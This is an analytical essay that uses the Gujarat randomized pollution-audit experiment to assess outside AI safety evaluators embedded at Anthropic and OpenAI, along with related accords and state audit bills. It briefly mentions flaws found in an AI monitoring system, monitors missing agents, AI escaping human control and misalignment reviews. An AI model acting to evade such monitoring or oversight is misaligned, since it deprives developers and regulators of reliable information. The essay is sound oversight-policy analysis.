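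Since 1996, Gujarat had required the plants most likely to pollute to submit an annual audit. Each plant hired and paid its own audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked fairly strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports.

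In practice, a plant could shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but carrying out an honest one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

The experiment made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
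3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, 233 under the new rules and 240 under the old ones. Near the end of the study, the engineering colleges also took readings at some plants under the old rules, so that both groups of auditors could be compared with independent measurements.

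Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They did especially badly on dust and soot, reporting 7% of plants over the limit when the re-checks found 59%. The new rules cut the overall share of false reports by 23 percentage points, to about 5%.

The improvement didn't come from using better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and those 15 reported more violations at the plants under the new rules.

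About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. The evidence that the plants became cleaner is therefore weaker than the evidence that the auditors became more honest.

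Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely used its harshest measures, closure warnings and cutting off utilities, against plants slightly over the limit, but used them in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed a plant's behaviour mainly where they were likely to lead to a serious penalty.

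Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Re-checks alone, for example, would still give auditors a reason to build a reputation for leniency, because plants would still choose them. The experiment lasted only two years, and the re-checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

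### Why independence on paper did less

Gujarat's auditors already counted as independent third parties before the experiment, and the experiment didn't change their title, qualifications or legal duties. Previously, an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client. The experiment stopped clients from choosing another auditor and introduced rules under which a false report could reduce the auditor's pay.

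A longer term for an agency's head, or one more outside director, may not change who benefits from a lenient decision or whether anyone notices a mistake. This could help explain why the studies of regulators and boards described earlier found weak effects of formal independence.

Honest audits might have changed nothing if Gujarat's regulator had lacked the formal powers to close plants and cut off their electricity. It already had those powers before the reform, but it lacked reliable information about which plants to punish. An AI regulator that could impose large fines but had poor information would be in a similar position.

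### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI soon pledged to do the same. These embedded evaluators are supposed to have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they could watch models during training, speak to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

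Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. One important difference is that a bank's regulator sends the examiners, while Anthropic chooses its own evaluators.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they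 assess. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is fairly close to Gujarat's old audit system, in which industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, the nonprofit that also examined the Hugging Face attack, is stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can criticise these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other METR staff who work with Anthropic can't see the embedded team's work.

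OpenAI had tried a smaller version before either company made its promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators found serious weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but they had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't disclose whether it had.

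### The White House accord and the state measures

On 29 September, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, a board committee and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees for safety, so the promise of an outside auditor matters more for them than the promise of a committee. But according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), nobody has settled how to fund these evaluators, how much they may see or whom they should report to.

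The table compares these arrangements with Gujarat's reformed audits.

| Design | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | What can the evaluator see? | Are the findings public? | Can the evaluator stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat after the reform | Researchers, at random | A central pool | The plant and its emissions | They go to the regulator | No, but the regulator can close the plant |
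| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Probably METR, since Anthropic has discussed pilots that nonprofits fund themselves | Most of what Anthropic's risk staff see | Yes, with redactions that METR can challenge | No |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not settled, but less than METR so far | Not settled, but with weaker rights than METR | No |
| OpenAI's summer pilot | OpenAI | Not stated | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary only | No |
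| White House accord | Each developer | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | No |

Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic supported according to The Decoder, provides for yearly independent audits from 2028. California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors.

Gujarat's old system already had compulsory yearly audits and officially certified auditors, and it still produced false reports. A legal duty to be audited makes it harder for a developer to cancel an audit that it expects to go badly, and a registry of auditors could help exclude those who have done poor work. But if a developer can pick any registered auditor and pay them directly, it can still choose a lenient one. The two measures would be much closer to Gujarat's reformed system if a state agency assigned auditors from the registry, paid them from a fee on all developers and had some of their work repeated.

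Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed stronger oversight in June 2026. According to The Decoder, the proposal would require qualified third parties to test models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. That power would provide the credible penalty that the voluntary arrangements lack. Amodei bases the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, but that agency relied on Boeing's own staff for much of its work on the 737 MAX.

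The EU's AI Office already has similar powers but isn't known to have used them.

### What the evaluators have done so far

By early December 2026, outsiders had carried out several reviews, but most of the new system had been promised and was not yet in place. OpenAI's pilot was complete, and METR's team had started work at Anthropic. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, was reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report under narrower terms, which require the company's approval to publish. OpenAI had named four groups that would place assessors inside the company. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, many details of how embedded evaluation would work were undecided. The Illinois audits were more than a year away.

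METR's reviews give some evidence that an evaluator can disagree with the developer that chose it. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

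Gujarat's old auditors routinely gave their clients the result they wanted, and METR evidently doesn't, so changing who pays may affect METR's honesty less than it affected theirs. It could matter more for commercial firms that want other contracts from the developer.

The terms for publishing also improved quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, although it made no redactions. They had begun the review before 15 October, when Anthropic announced new terms for METR that removed the veto.

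The negotiations show how easily such terms can be weakened. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports. Neither company has a legal duty to keep the terms it eventually offers.

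### Would the Gujarat reforms work for AI?

Outside evaluators can be captured too. METR may not need Anthropic's money, but it can't do this work without Anthropic's permission, so it has a reason to avoid serious conflict with the company. Evaluators also rely on employees to tell them where to look. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, CNBC reports. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, which would leave evaluators with less information whoever is right about the dismissals.

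If a public body assigned evaluators for a fixed period, the first problem would be reduced because the developer couldn't replace an evaluator who criticized it. This would help less with the second problem unless the law also protected staff who answer evaluators' questions.

A shortage of skilled people is harder to solve. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to assign, while CNBC describes AI evaluators as a handful of small groups. Developers also worry about leaks to rivals, and one measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. With three qualified groups and three developers, random assignment would be little more than taking turns. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business, which seems sensible for AI. The planned $2 billion from Anthropic and Accenture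 could pay to train more evaluators, but many might depend on the industry for work.

Re-checks would also need to be more frequent. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one of them re-checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At the same rate, an evaluator who makes one bad major judgement in a year has only a 20% chance of having it re-checked. There are few major judgements at each developer, so a second team could reasonably review all of them.

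Secrecy is already limiting what the public learns. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, but readers can't check its reasoning.

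Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that revealing what drives the speedup could help other developers go faster and so increase the danger. This is a serious argument, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets.

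In Gujarat, auditors sent their reports to a regulator that could act on them. As a compromise, an AI developer could likewise give a regulator the unredacted report and publish a shorter version. The regulator would need secure systems and enough experts to understand the report, but the report could have consequences without the public seeing every detail.

The most serious objection is that AI risk is much harder to measure than pollution. A pollutant has a legal limit, and a second inspector can remeasure it with the same equipment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about situations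 outside the test. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be difficult because nobody knows the right answer to many of the most important questions. Two honest teams could also disagree, and treating every disagreement as an error would push evaluators towards the safest conventional opinion.

The analogy works better for facts about a developer's conduct. A second team can check whether the safeguards were on during a test, how many agents the monitoring system missed, when staff first saw a warning and whether they told the board. Outsiders lacked these facts after the Hugging Face attack. An auditor whom the developer neither chose nor paid could establish many of them without first determining how dangerous the models are.
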